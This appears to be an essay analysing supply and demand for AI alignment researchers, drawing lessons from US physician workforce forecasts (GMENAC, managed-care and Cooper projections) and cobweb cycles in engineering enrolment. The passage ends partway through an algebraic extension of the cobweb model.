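In 31 interviews that yams and colleagues held in early 2024, safety teams at AI companies most wanted experienced "iterators" to work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff put "amplifiers", who manage people and projects, ahead of iterators. Funders of independent researchers thought they already had plenty of talented applicants. An Anthropic employee commented that managers were the top hiring priority for the company's interpretability team, and that it had struggled to find any.

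John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said that many talented juniors were entering the field but that organisations couldn't absorb them, mainly because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Employers therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. Some interviewees thought a three-month fellowship was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

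Some larger organisations had enough candidates to hire more people, but internal limits on headcount prevented them from doing so.

The pattern was much the same in April 2026. Many fellowships admitted fewer people than they had room for, despite a long queue of applicants. Even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, so some of the rejected applicants could probably have done the work. Senior posts remained hard to fill, especially in research management, which doesn't require being an outstanding researcher. The field therefore seems to have both unmet demand for senior people and a surplus of juniors, and a single total for "alignment researchers" could make supply appear to match demand.

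Still, interviews are weak evidence of how large either gap is. Teichman calls the 2025 report a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study". Employers lose nothing by saying that good people are hard to find. Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, in *How to Define Labour Shortage*, report that more than 80% of industrial companies in Hungary complained of a shortage, though barely 2% of their jobs were vacant. Both figures can be true, since a company with one empty post in fifty may still complain, but the complaints alone would suggest a much bigger problem. They also cite a study of Russian firms in which those that complained of a shortage paid less than average and didn't raise wages in response. An alignment nonprofit that can't find a research lead may be struggling because it offers much less than the AI companies do.

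Vacancy counts can also understate a shortage. Köllő and colleagues point out that many firms never create a post because they don't expect to fill it. Similarly, an alignment organisation with nobody free to supervise a beginner has no reason to advertise a junior post. Interviewing the organisation is a good way to find this out.

Interviews with employers don't show what organisations that don't exist yet will need. One reader of the 2024 report said that asking existing employers how many "connectors" (people who open up new lines of work) they need was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. In reply, yams said the report had deliberately said little about the needs of new organisations.

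MATS also has an interest in the answer, since it trains researchers and both reports invite donations. The finding that employers can't absorb juniors runs against that interest, which makes it more credible. Nobody has formally checked how well the 2024 findings still apply. Teichman told a reader who asked that the categories still seemed sound but the emphasis seemed to be shifting, partly because employers expect AI to take over much of the iterators' work.

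### Whether need exceeds funded posts

In a comment on the 2024 report, yams made the most direct argument that need far exceeds the number of funded posts. Many interviewees had wanted about 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and only a connector or two. Yams concluded that each research agenda could probably take on more than 100 additional iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. Ten such agendas would employ over 1,000 more people, more than McAleese's entire count.

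A reader objected that returns diminish, because if 100 people already study interpretability, they have probably found most of the easy results. yams replied that the backlog of experiments was so large that the threshold should be a few orders of magnitude higher. Even two orders of magnitude would mean 10,000 people on interpretability alone, and the interviews don't come close to supporting that.

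Researchers with a backlog of experiments may wish for 50 more people, but that wish isn't demand if nobody has budgeted for them. It isn't quite need either, because the backlog shows only that researchers can think of more experiments than they have time to run, which is true in most sciences. It doesn't show how much the extra experiments would reduce the risk from AI.

There is good reason to think that need exceeds demand, because the people who pay for alignment research receive only a small part of the benefit. If a company finds a way to stop models from deceiving their users, its competitors' customers gain too, and so does everyone else whom those models affect. Employers who weigh only their own benefit will hire fewer researchers than would be best for society. A funder can't use this argument to work out whether the gap is 200 people or 20,000.

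If there is much more work to do than money to pay researchers, training more people won't close the gap without more funding for jobs. If there is work for 3,000 researchers, money to employ 1,000, and 1,300 qualified candidates, training another 300 people would raise the number without jobs from 300 to 600. Funding 300 more jobs instead would employ the 300 candidates who don't have one, provided that someone had time to supervise them.

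## What went wrong with physician forecasts

Physician forecasts are the best-known attempts to plan training a decade or more ahead, and many have passed their target dates. In the United States, forecasters projected a shortage in 1959, surpluses from 1980 to the mid-1990s, and a shortage again from about 2002. They usually got the number of physicians roughly right, and most of their errors came from estimating how many the country would want.

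In 1959, consultants to the Surgeon General estimated the need for physicians and projected that the country would be 40,000 short by 1975. According to the Health Resources and Services Administration's *The Physician Workforce* (2008), their report helped persuade the federal government to pay for more medical schools and let in more foreign-trained physicians. *Medical Education and Societal Needs* (Ahern, Tarlov and Sloan, 1983) describes the expansion that followed. Congress began to fund construction in 1963, and later offered money for running costs to schools that enlarged their classes. In 1968 the main medical associations agreed that schools should expand until every qualified applicant could get a place. Between 1965 and 1982, the number of medical schools rose from 89 to 127, and the number of first-year students from about 9,000 to more than 17,000.

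### GMENAC and the surplus of 2000

By the mid-1970s Congress had decided that the country had enough physicians, but that too many of them were in the wrong specialties and places. The Senate considered strict quotas on specialist training, but in 1976 the government instead set up the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC) to study the problem. Jacoby, who directed the office that staffed the committee, gives an inside account in *Physician Manpower* (1981).

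The staff projected supply by starting with the physicians practising in 1978, subtracting those who would leave and adding graduates. They used the training histories of 160,000 physicians to work out how residents move between specialties. Estimating requirements took much more judgement. For each condition, a panel of experts estimated how many people needed care, what share of them should see a physician in the specialty, how often they should go, and how many of the visits a nurse or other clinician could handle. The panel for general internal medicine did this for about 400 categories of disease.

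Errors multiply in a calculation like this. Suppose a million people have a condition, and the panel estimates that 60% of them need care, half of those should see a specialist, and each should go twice a year. That makes 600,000 visits a year, which would require 150 specialists handling 4,000 each. If the correct figures are all 10% higher than the panel's three estimates, the country needs about 200 specialists.

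Jacoby reports these totals:

| | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected supply | 535,750 | 642,950 |
| Estimated requirement | 466,000 | 498,250 |
| Surplus | 69,750 | 144,700 |

GMENAC advised medical schools to cut entry to at least 10% below its 1978 level by 1984. Because classes had grown since 1978, this meant a 17% cut from 1980–81, according to the committee's summary. The American College of Physicians (1981) quoted both figures in its response. Later accounts often give only one figure, but both describe the same recommendation. GMENAC also wanted severe limits on the entry of foreign medical graduates.

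The College supported voluntary restraint but thought the estimates were far too rough to justify a cut of any particular size. GMENAC had told its panels to describe the care people should get in 1990, assuming that neither money nor distance would stop anyone from getting it. Some subspecialty panels had only one to three members. The infectious diseases panel called for 4,478 specialists, but a second group within GMENAC looked at the same data and said 1,995 would be enough.

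GMENAC's own margin of error was also wide. Jacoby explains that the committee treated any specialty as near balance if its supply was between 80% and 120% of the requirement. The total supply projected for 1990 was 115% of the requirement, within that range. The margin for the total should perhaps be narrower, because errors in separate specialties might partly cancel out, but the projection was still weak evidence of a real surplus in 1990. The 29% surplus projected for 2000 was outside the margin, but 2000 was twenty years away.

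A forecast based on demand showed a much smaller surplus. In 1982 the federal Bureau of Health Professions assumed that each person's use of medical care would keep rising, and projected that the country would require 570,200 physicians in 1990 and have 591,200, a surplus of only 21,000. Ahern and colleagues presented both forecasts without choosing between them, although Tarlov had chaired GMENAC.

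### The managed-care forecasts

In the 1990s many planners expected HMOs, the fixed-fee health plans, to take over much of American medicine. In 1994 Jonathan Weiner estimated how many physicians the country would need if they did. *The Physician Workforce of the United States* (Green, Dodoo and colleagues, 2004) lists his adjustments. He added 8% because HMO members differed from the population in age and sex, 4% to cover the uninsured and people on Medicaid, and 10% for care that members got outside their plans. He then subtracted 15% because HMO physicians were less productive than others. Multiplied together, the four adjustments add only 5%, so his estimate depended almost entirely on the HMOs' staffing and on how many people would join.

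Weiner assumed that managed care would cover between 40% and 65% of the population, and projected a surplus of about 165,000 physicians in 2000, all of them specialists. Other forecasters projected smaller surpluses. California Healthline's *Physician Surplus* reports estimates of 80,000 from the Council on Graduate Medical Education (COGME), GMENAC's successor; 73,000 from the Bureau of Health Professions; and 31,000 from Richard Cooper, a physician who studied the workforce. The highest estimate was five times the lowest, even though the date was only five or six years away.

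The strictest HMOs, which Weiner had used as the model, grew more slowly than expected, partly because patients wanted a wider choice of physicians. The staffing figures were also doubtful because they left out the specialist care that HMO members got from physicians outside their plans. A 1997 study described by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) counted that care and found that HMO members used nearly as many physicians per head as everyone else.

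By then a physician surplus had become the consensus forecast. The Institute of Medicine's *The Nation's Physician Workforce* (1996) advised against new medical schools or larger classes, and recommended limiting the number of residencies funded by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Its committee did say it preferred too many physicians to too few. Cooper, a critic of such forecasts, wrote in AANS Neurosurgeon's *Adjusted Needs Modeling the Specialty Physician Workforce* that Weiner's forecast led to a call to close 20 medical schools.

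### Cooper's shortage

Cooper thought forecasters should look at the economy instead of adding up diseases and visits. *Weighing the Evidence for Expanding Physician Supply* (Cooper, 2004) gives a rule of thumb, based on past trends, that when the economy grows by 1%, health spending eventually grows by about 1.5%, the health workforce by 1.2% and the number of physicians by 0.75%. Spending lags the economy by three to five years, and the number of physicians lags further because schools take time to expand.

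Cooper assumed that real GDP per head would grow by 2% a year. Under the rule, the country would then need 1.5% more physicians per head each year, or about 35% more after twenty years. Supply per head was levelling off, so Cooper projected a deficit of up to 200,000 physicians by 2020 or 2025, a fifth of the workforce the country would need.

COGME reversed its forecast at about the same time. In 1994 it had projected a surplus of 120,000 specialists in 2020. In 2003 it projected a shortage of about 85,000 physicians in 2020, mostly specialists. HRSA says the forecast changed because strict HMOs hadn't spread, more graduates had chosen primary care, and COGME had adopted Cooper's view that economic growth raises demand. COGME then recommended 15% more medical students by 2013.

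Cooper's rule has two weaknesses. It assumes that past spending is a good guide to what people will want, so it would count wasteful care as demand. It also relies on a correlation. Cooper found that differences in income explained more than 80% of the differences in physician numbers between states, but physicians may prefer to work where people are rich. Cooper replied that economic growth sets a ceiling on health spending rather than causing it, and that patients and new technology push spending up to that ceiling.

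### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | Target year | Projected balance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General's consultants, 1959 | 1975 | 40,000 too few | The government expanded training, and by 1976 Congress thought supply was adequate |
| GMENAC, 1980 | 2000 | 145,000 too many | There were more physicians than GMENAC projected, but no general glut |
| Weiner, 1994 | 2000 | 165,000 too many | Strict HMOs grew slowly, and no glut appeared |
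| COGME, 1994 | 2020 | 120,000 specialists too many | COGME itself projected a shortage nine years later |
| COGME, 2003 | 2020 | 85,000 too few | Nobody can count demand directly, so the size of any shortage depends on the model |
| Cooper, 2004 | 2020–2025 | Up to 200,000 too few | The same problem applies, and the economy grew more slowly than Cooper assumed |

Growth per head in the United States was well below 2% over those two decades, which included the 2008 financial crisis and a pandemic. Under Cooper's rule, 1% growth would require only 16% more physicians per head after twenty years, compared with 35% at 2% growth.

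The forecasts of supply were much more accurate. Green and colleagues compared them with the number of physicians in 2000, counted by each forecaster's own definition. GMENAC had projected 643,000, and the actual number was 674,000. Forecasts by the American Medical Association in 1988 and COGME in 1994 were also between 3% and 5% too low. GMENAC came that close after twenty years partly by luck. By 1983, Ahern and colleagues had noticed that fewer students were entering medical school than GMENAC had assumed (17,254 instead of 18,151) but more foreign graduates were arriving (4,500 instead of 4,100), so the errors roughly cancelled.

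Planners elsewhere have done worse over shorter periods. Roberfroid and colleagues found that a French projection from 1982 was 9.7% too high after six years, and an Australian one from 2001 was 7.3% too low after three. The AAMC compared ten projections of American supply in 2020 with an estimate of the actual number. Five had ranges that contained the estimate, which is not impressive because seven of the ten dated from 2015 or later, when most of the physicians who would be working in 2020 were already practising or in training. The earliest projections missed by the most, some too high and one too low.

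A projected surplus is the difference between two large numbers, supply and requirement, so a small percentage error in either can cause a much larger percentage error in the surplus. GMENAC's supply projection for 2000 was 31,000 physicians too low, which is under 5% of all physicians but more than a fifth of the projected surplus. If its requirement estimate was 10% too low, that error alone made the projected surplus 50,000 too high.

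The number of physicians who found work differed from GMENAC's requirement by much more than 10%. In 2000 the country had 35% more physicians than GMENAC thought it would need. By that standard there was a surplus of 176,000, which was larger than GMENAC had projected. Green and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2004, when the country had one physician for every 376 people and GMENAC's standards implied one for every 523. Most specialties had more physicians than the standards called for, though psychiatry was among the exceptions.

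Whether GMENAC was wrong therefore depends on whether the extra physicians did any good. The Institute of Medicine found no firm evidence that an oversupply improves access or quality. Green and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which places with many generalists, such as Miami, did no better than others on death rates or patient satisfaction. Cooper argued that Americans go without more necessary care than they receive unnecessary care. If so, physicians still had useful work to do. The evidence doesn't settle this, but many readers of GMENAC's report were clearly wrong to infer from a surplus over need that physicians would soon be short of work.

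Need-based forecasts can also be too low. *Pitfalls encountered while projecting the future Israeli anesthesiologist workforce* compares forecasts from 2005 with a survey in 2021. The estimates of need were too low because Israel's population grew faster than the forecasters had assumed. The share of people over 65 rose too, and more births meant more caesarean sections.

Falling productivity explains some of the missing American surplus. Cooper cites surveys in which the number of patients each physician saw fell by 1.2% a year from 1982 to 1999, mainly because visits became longer and more complex. Over seventeen years that adds up to a fall of about 19%, so the same number of visits would take 23% more physicians. GMENAC projected a surplus for 2000 equal to 29% of the physicians required. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because GMENAC made its own assumptions about productivity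 and because a longer visit may be better care. Still, a decline of about 1% a year, which hardly anyone would notice at the time, could offset most of a large projected surplus.

Working hours also changed. In its baseline projection for 2005 to 2020, HRSA expected the number of physicians to rise by 16% but their total hours by only 13%, because more physicians would be women or near retirement, and both groups worked fewer hours on average.

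The growth of other professions that can do some of a physician's work should have made the forecast surplus worse. The country had about 26,000 nurse practitioners, nurse midwives and physician assistants in 1980, and about 165,000 nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 2004. Physicians stayed busy anyway, so demand for care must have grown even more than the number of physicians suggests.

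Forecasters still find it difficult to account for substitution between professions. HRSA projects that in 2036 the United States will be short of 68,020 primary care physicians but have 74,770 more nurse practitioners and 13,190 more physician assistants in primary care than it needs. The AAMC Research and Action Institute doubts that both could happen together, because clinics that can't find a physician will hire someone else. If each of the 87,960 surplus clinicians did about three-quarters of a physician's work, they would fill the whole gap. Preliminary results from a newer model, which AAMC built with the research organisation RAND, suggest that they could fill it within a decade. In other specialties, the model projects shortages for at least thirty years, because nurse practitioners can take over less of the work.

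### Forecasts, budgets and training places

Forecasts changed policy, though often by less than the forecasters wanted. GMENAC asked for a 17% cut in medical school entry. According to Green and colleagues, conventional medical schools had almost the same number of students in 1989–90 as in 1980–81. Schools of osteopathic medicine, whose graduates also practise as physicians, more than doubled their enrolment over twenty years. Together, the two kinds of school had about 10% more students in 2000–01 than when GMENAC reported.

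The federal government reduced its general funding for medical schools after the report. But it also changed hospital payments in a way that, according to HRSA, accidentally gave teaching hospitals more reason to take foreign graduates. Medicare paid hospitals extra for training residents, with no limit on the number. American schools weren't producing more graduates, so the hospitals recruited abroad. The Institute of Medicine counted 12,433 foreign graduates in residencies and fellowships in 1988 and 22,706 in 1993. GMENAC had asked for fewer foreign graduates, and no forecaster had called for the increase.

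Congress capped Medicare-funded residencies in 1997 both because of forecasts of a physician surplus and to save money. That year, a group of medical organisations, including the AMA and AAMC, said the country was close to a serious oversupply of physicians and asked for a limit. Congress put one into the Balanced Budget Act, a law meant to reduce the deficit, and did not lift it when the forecasts changed. By 2004, COGME wanted to loosen the cap and AAMC had asked the government to remove it.

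The order of events helps show what caused each swing. The 1959 forecast came several years before the funding, so it probably had some influence. In the 1970s, Congress decided there were enough physicians before GMENAC first met, so GMENAC's forecast can't have started that change, although it gave people a reason to continue it.

Canada cut medical school capacity in the 1990s largely to reduce spending. Cooper links the cut to the theory that physicians make it easier for patients to use care, so a country with fewer physicians would spend less. A better forecast of demand wouldn't have prevented a cut made for that reason. By 2004 Ontario and British Columbia had announced new medical schools, Canada's first in 35 years. Britain was also short of doctors and had promised 10,000 more within five years. It planned to recruit most of them from other countries, since new medical students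 couldn't qualify and gain experience in time.

### Judging a forecast that people act on

Some planners object to judging forecasts by what happened. If a committee projects a surplus and schools prevent it by training fewer people, the committee has done its job. This argument partly defends GMENAC. *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy* notes that GMENAC projected a surplus for 2000 on the condition that nobody intervened early and strongly.

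There were more physicians in 2000 than GMENAC projected, so cuts in training can't explain why the surplus it forecast didn't appear. In principle, though, a surplus forecast can prove wrong because schools and governments respond to it by training fewer physicians.

COGME has a better case that its forecast changed the outcome. HRSA says that reports of too many specialists led more graduates to choose primary care in the mid-to-late 1990s. This shift could have reduced the surplus of specialists that COGME projected for 2020. It could hardly have affected the supply in 2000, because a graduate who started a five-year surgical residency in 1995 would only just have finished. COGME also overestimated the growth of strict HMOs, and the shift to primary care had nothing to do with that error.

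A fair test therefore checks the parts of a forecast separately. Dutch planners have used projections since 2000 to help decide how many general practitioners to train, so comparing projected and actual numbers would partly test whether the government took their advice. Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden (2013), in *The accuracy of general practitioner workforce projections*, avoided this by putting the actual number of trainees into the model, with historical averages for everything else, and comparing the results with the number of GPs between 1998 and 2011. This tests the supply model without counting the effects of policies it influenced as errors. Estimates of requirements need a separate check against things the forecast couldn't have changed, such as population growth.

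The same problem has come up recently in American emergency medicine, where a widely cited 2020 forecast projected a substantial surplus of physicians by 2030. *Post-Pandemic Evaluation of Emergency Medicine Workforce Stability* reports that the forecast influenced trainees' choice of specialty and hospitals' plans for new residencies, and questions its assumptions of steady demand and low turnover. If trainees avoid the specialty and there is no surplus in 2030, the forecast could look like a useful warning even if it was wrong from the start. To find out whether it was wrong, researchers will have to rerun the model with the number of people who actually trained.

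### Which errors carry over to alignment

The mistake that applies most directly to alignment is confusing need with jobs. GMENAC estimated how many physicians it would take to give people the care they should have, and the country employed far more than that, so readers who treated the estimate as a job forecast expected too little work. In alignment, need probably exceeds the number of funded posts, so a funder who made the same mistake would train people for jobs that don't exist.

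Weiner's mistake is also easy to repeat. Weiner used a few HMOs with unusual patients and staffing to represent the whole country, so the forecast depended on everyone else becoming like them. Anyone who projects demand for alignment researchers from the hiring plans of one or two AI companies takes the same risk, because those companies may change their plans and others may not copy them.

Planners in both fields also control only some of the routes into the profession. When American medical schools stopped growing, hospitals filled their residencies from abroad. If funders cut alignment fellowships because they expected a surplus, AI companies could still recruit software engineers and physicists directly, so supply might fall by much less than the cut. AI systems could also substitute for alignment researchers, as nurse practitioners did for physicians, but they could take over more of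 the work much sooner.

The accuracy of physician supply forecasts doesn't carry over to alignment researchers. GMENAC's supply forecast came within 5% because the physician workforce is well recorded and slow to change, whereas simple projections of the number of alignment researchers in 2030 differ more than fourfold. An alignment planner therefore has to estimate both how many researchers will be needed, which GMENAC failed to do for physicians, and how many there will be, which was much easier for GMENAC.

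Alignment training can also change faster than medical training in response to a forecast. A committee wanted medical schools to shrink by 17%, but there were more than 120 of them, each with its own faculty and budget, and they could largely ignore it. That was fortunate if Cooper was right about demand. Coefficient Giving, AI safety's largest philanthropic funder, could halve the number of fellowships within a year because of one bad forecast. It could also restore them within a year, much less time than it takes to build a new medical school, but only if the people who ran the programmes and supervised the fellows hadn't moved on to other work.

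## Boom and bust among engineers

The United States has no national plan for how many engineers to train. Students choose the subject and employers set the pay, yet the number of new students has swung widely. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, counts about 30,000 students who started full-time engineering degrees in 1950, 79,000 in 1957, 52,000 in 1973 and 115,000 in 1982. If the training lag alone can cause swings like these, alignment could go from a glut of researchers to a shortage without any funder making a bad forecast.

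### How a cobweb cycle works

A *cobweb cycle* is a repeating swing between glut and shortage that occurs because students choose a field based on current salaries but finish training years later. The National Academy of Engineering's *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* (2018) gives the example of NASA, whose founding in 1958 suddenly raised the demand for engineers. A new engineer takes about four years to train, so salaries jump and employers complain of a shortage. The high salaries attract more students than employers will want to hire at those salaries. When those students graduate, salaries fall, people talk of a glut, and enrolment drops. Four years later, engineers are scarce again. On a graph of salaries against the number of engineers, the market's path around equilibrium looks like a cobweb.

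The algebra is short if every quantity is a percentage above or below its balanced level:

salary this year = −b × graduates this year

graduates this year = d × salary L years ago

Here *b* is how many per cent the salary falls when there are 1% more graduates, *d* is how many per cent more students enrol when the salary is 1% higher, and *L* is the training lag. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

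salary this year = −bd × salary L years ago

Because of the minus sign, a salary that is too high is followed *L* years later by one that is too low, so a full cycle takes 2*L* years. The swings shrink and the market settles if *bd* is below 1, but they grow if it is above 1.

Suppose training takes four years, *b* is 0.4 and *d* is 2, so that *bd* is 0.8. A salary that starts 10% too high then leads to this sequence:

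| Year | Salary | Students who enrol that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% too high | 20% too many |
| 4 | 8% too low | 16% too few |
| 8 | 6.4% too high | 13% too many |
| 12 | 5.1% too low | 10% too few |
| 16 | 4.1% too high | 8% too many |

After sixteen years, the error is still 40% of its original size. A shorter training lag would speed up the cycle, but each swing would still be 80% as large as the one before.

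The example exaggerates how much one class matters, because it treats the salary as depending only on the newest graduates. If each class is 5% of all working engineers, a class 20% too large adds only 1% to their number. Salaries therefore fall less than in the example. But the extra engineers stay for decades, so the glut, though smaller, lasts longer.

### Freeman's model and Syverson's forecast

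The best-known application to engineers is by the economist Richard Freeman. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, used American data from 1948 to 1972. Syverson sets out the two main equations:

first-year enrolment = a₁ × engineers' starting salary − a₂ × salaries in other professions + a₃ × last year's enrolment

starting salary = −c₀ × new graduates + c₁ × research and development spending + c₂ × output of durable goods

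The cobweb comes from a₁ and c₀, which correspond to *d* and *b* above. The other terms let demand change for reasons unrelated to students. The model includes last year's enrolment because enrolment adjusts gradually.

*Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor* (Freeman, 1982), a later review of such studies, describes engineering's swings as "stable and dampened", which corresponds to *bd* below 1. Only a considerable shock would make supply overshoot badly. One reason is that students respond slowly. Across the professions in the review, a 1% rise in salary typically attracts less than 1% more students in the first year but 3% to 4% more if it lasts, so a brief rise ends before most of the response arrives.

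Syverson, then a master's student at Virginia Tech, repeated Freeman's analysis. For Freeman's first version, which stopped in 1967, Syverson's equations fitted less well than the originals, and the coefficient on durable-goods output had the wrong sign. Syverson put this down partly to poor data from the late 1940s. The 1948–1972 version matched much better, with nearly all the estimates close to Freeman's. Research and development (R&D) spending alone explained 94% of the variation in starting salaries.

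Syverson then extended the data to 1986 and combined the equations into one. In the combined equation, a 1% rise in R&D spending was associated with 0.35% more first-year engineering students. A 1% rise in the number of engineering graduates was associated with 0.26% fewer, and a 1% rise in other graduates' salaries with 1.2% fewer. Including the size of the college-age population added almost nothing to the equation. Engineering's share of first-year students fell during the 1960s while the number of 18-year-olds was rising, and engineering enrolment boomed around 1980 as that growth ended.

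These estimates give a rough idea of how strong the cobweb is. If one class is 10% too large, a fixed share of each class graduates after four years, and nothing else changes, then under Syverson's equation the class five years later is about 6% too small, and the class four years after that is about 4% too large. The swings fade, as Freeman found, but a cycle takes about nine years.

The equation's short-term forecasts were fairly accurate. Fitted to data up to 1984, it was 0.2% too low for 1985 and 3% too low for 1986. But repeating the previous year's number would also have come close, at 2% and 4% too high.

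The forecast to 2000 was a harder test. For the central scenario, Syverson assumed that R&D spending and durable-goods output would grow by 2% a year and that other graduates' salaries would rise 1% a year faster than inflation. The table compares the resulting forecast with the enrolment recorded in Science and Engineering Indicators' *Undergraduate enrollment in engineering and engineering technology programs* (2006).

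| Year | Syverson's forecast | Actual first-year enrolment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 92,712 | 95,453 | −3% |
| 1989 | 103,922 | 95,420 | +9% |
| 1991 | 112,987 | 93,002 | +21% |
| 1993 | 112,067 | 88,875 | +26% |
| 1995 | 103,515 | 86,299 | +20% |
| 1997 | 99,517 | 90,882 | +10% |
| 2000 | 105,366 | 101,773 | +4% |

Syverson's forecast for enrolment in 2000 was nearly right, but only by coincidence. Syverson expected a boom that would peak in 1992 and fade by 1997, but enrolment kept drifting down until the mid-1990s and then recovered. Syverson also ran six other scenarios with faster or slower growth in one of the inputs, and all of them were too high in both 1991 and 1993. The scenarios for 2000 ranged from about 75,000 to 190,000 students, too wide a range to help anyone decide how many lecturers to hire.

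Some of the error may come from things the model leaves out. The National Academies' *Raising Public Awareness of Engineering* mentions anecdotal reports that some schools put more of their limited faculty into doctoral programmes in the 1980s and restricted undergraduate places. If so, enrolment no longer showed how many students wanted to be engineers. The report also suggests that H-1B visas, which let employers bring in skilled foreign workers, weakened the job market for graduates in the 1990s. These visas can't explain why enrolment started falling, because they were introduced eight years after the decline began.

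The inputs could also be at fault. To find out, someone would have to rerun the equation with the actual figures for R&D spending, output and salaries, as Van Greuningen and colleagues did with trainee numbers for Dutch GPs. That would test Freeman's theory more fairly, but a good result would help planners little, because they have to guess the inputs too.

### Do students look ahead?

A cobweb depends on students repeating the same mistake. If high salaries reliably led to a glut four years later, a sensible student would enrol when salaries were low. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*: people use all the information they have and don't make systematic errors.

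Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, built a model in which students can anticipate future salaries. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version with four parts. Salaries depend on the total number of engineers and on demand for them. The number of entrants depends on the career earnings they expect, the appeal of other professions and the previous year's entry. The total number of engineers changes as people enter and leave. The fourth part is how students form their expectations. Ryoo and Rosen tried several possibilities, including current salaries alone, past salaries, future salaries, and past and future salaries together. They concluded that students look ahead to some extent, so enrolment should be less volatile than in a simple cobweb model.

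The difference is clearest after a lasting rise in demand. Suppose, with the earlier values of *b* and *d*, that the rise would push salaries up by 10% if the number of graduates stayed the same. If students look only at current pay, 20% more of them enrol. When they graduate, salaries are only 2% above the old level, so the next group is only 4% larger than normal. When that group graduates four years later, salaries are back up to 8.4% above the old level. Students who could foresee this would increase enrolment by 11% at once. They would graduate into salaries 5.6% above the old level, just enough to justify their choice, and enrolment and salaries would then stay steady.

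Students in Ryoo and Rosen's model still respond strongly to career prospects, so large swings in demand can cause large swings in enrolment. American demand for engineers did vary widely. Federal R&D budgets rose quickly in the 1950s, came under pressure from the mid-1960s and grew again from the late 1970s, largely because of defence. Enrolment peaked in 1957, 1965 and 1982. In a pure cobweb model with a four-year training lag, enrolment peaks every eight years. That matches the gap between the first two peaks, but the next gap was seventeen years, which changes in R&D spending explain better.

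It is hard to tell from enrolment data whether students forecast salaries or, as in the cobweb model, react to current ones, because present and future salaries usually move together. If a rise in demand lasts, both kinds of student will enrol. They should behave differently when a very large class is still at university. A student who looks ahead will avoid the field right away, while one who looks only at current pay won't react until that class has graduated and pay has dropped.

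Syverson's estimates offer slight evidence that students look ahead. Enrolment tends to be lower when enrolment two years before was high, although those earlier students are still in school and can't yet have affected salaries. But Syverson treats this as part of gradual adjustment, and it may only mean that enrolment drifts back to normal after an unusual year.

A boom followed by a slump doesn't prove that students are short-sighted. In *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, a study of Canadian scientists and engineers, Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006) found that if students had rational expectations, a one-time improvement in R&D funding would first raise the number of science graduates. The number would then fall below its normal level and stay there for a long time while the market absorbed the extra graduates.

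Evidence from other professions is mixed. Syverson cites a study by Pashigian that found no cobweb among American lawyers, whose numbers adjust too slowly, and one by Berger that found students chose their subject based more on predicted lifetime earnings than on starting pay. But Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, found that when biomedical scientists' relative pay rose by 1%, about 3.4% more students started doctorates in the same year, even though they wouldn't be on the job market for at least five years. The data cover only twelve years, though, and even a careful student might use current pay as the best available guide to future pay.

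Ryoo and Rosen probably make the stronger case against the simple cobweb model for undergraduate engineers, but that doesn't mean students forecast well. Blume-Kohout and Clack point out that Ryoo and Rosen themselves doubt whether young adults know enough to make such forecasts. Participants in a National Academies discussion of the model added that turning points appear in the data only years after they happen, which matters more for a doctorate than for a four-year degree. A whole cohort can therefore forecast carefully and still miss the year when demand starts to fall.

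### Petroleum engineers and computer scientists

Petroleum engineering shows how this can happen. Crude oil cost more than $100 a barrel for most of the period from 2011 to mid-2014, and companies wanted engineers to drill for it. Kuehn and Salzman's overview *The Engineering Labor Market* (2018), which has the same title as Ryoo and Rosen's earlier paper, looked at pay in several engineering fields between 2005 and 2014. Petroleum engineers' pay rose by far the most sharply, while pay for civil, industrial and mechanical engineers hardly rose. Chemical engineers' pay rose too, probably because some of them worked in the oil industry.

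More students enrolled in petroleum engineering programmes. The oil price then collapsed, falling briefly below $30 a barrel in early 2016. A student who chose the subject in 2013 would have graduated in 2017, after two years of layoffs in the industry. Enrolment fell sharply in the years after the crash.

Changes in the price of oil started this sequence, although the pattern resembles a cobweb cycle. A student in 2013 could have allowed for competition from everyone else in the programme and still been caught out, because few people expected oil to lose more than two-thirds of its value. The training lag meant that large classes kept graduating after the jobs had gone, but it didn't cause the bust.

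Enrolment in American computer science also soared in the late 1990s, slumped after the dot-com crash and later grew well past its old peak. By 2025 graduates were finding it harder to get entry-level programming jobs, and many departments reported smaller intakes. Students may have been reacting to the current job market, as in the cobweb model. Or they may have been looking ahead, since a student who expects AI to write most code by 2030 has reason to avoid the degree whatever programmers earn today. In the first case, enrolment should recover soon after hiring does, but in the second it could stay low even while employers are short of programmers. Alignment employers recruit from the same pool, so a smaller intake in 2025 would leave them fewer new graduates to choose from starting around 2029.

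### Filling posts without waiting for graduates

Syverson acknowledges that Freeman's model is less suitable if many people become engineers without taking an engineering degree. According to Kuehn and Salzman, between a fifth and a quarter of Americans who say they work as engineers have degrees in other subjects, and nearly 12% have no degree or other post-secondary qualification. There is also a large reserve of people who trained as engineers but do other work. In 2013, only 38% of people with a bachelor's degree in engineering worked as engineers. Many of the others are managers or have been out of practice for years, but employers can get some of them back by raising salaries.

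Immigration has a similar effect. The National Academy of Engineering estimates that, since the expansion of temporary skilled visas in 1990, the number of engineers has been able to adjust within about a year. It expects faster cycles and smaller changes in pay as a result.

A small addition to the algebra shows why. Suppose each 1% on the salary also brings in *m* per cent more workers from elsewhere within the same year, measured against the size of a normal graduating class. The multiplier then changes from −bd to:

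−bd ÷ (1 + bm)

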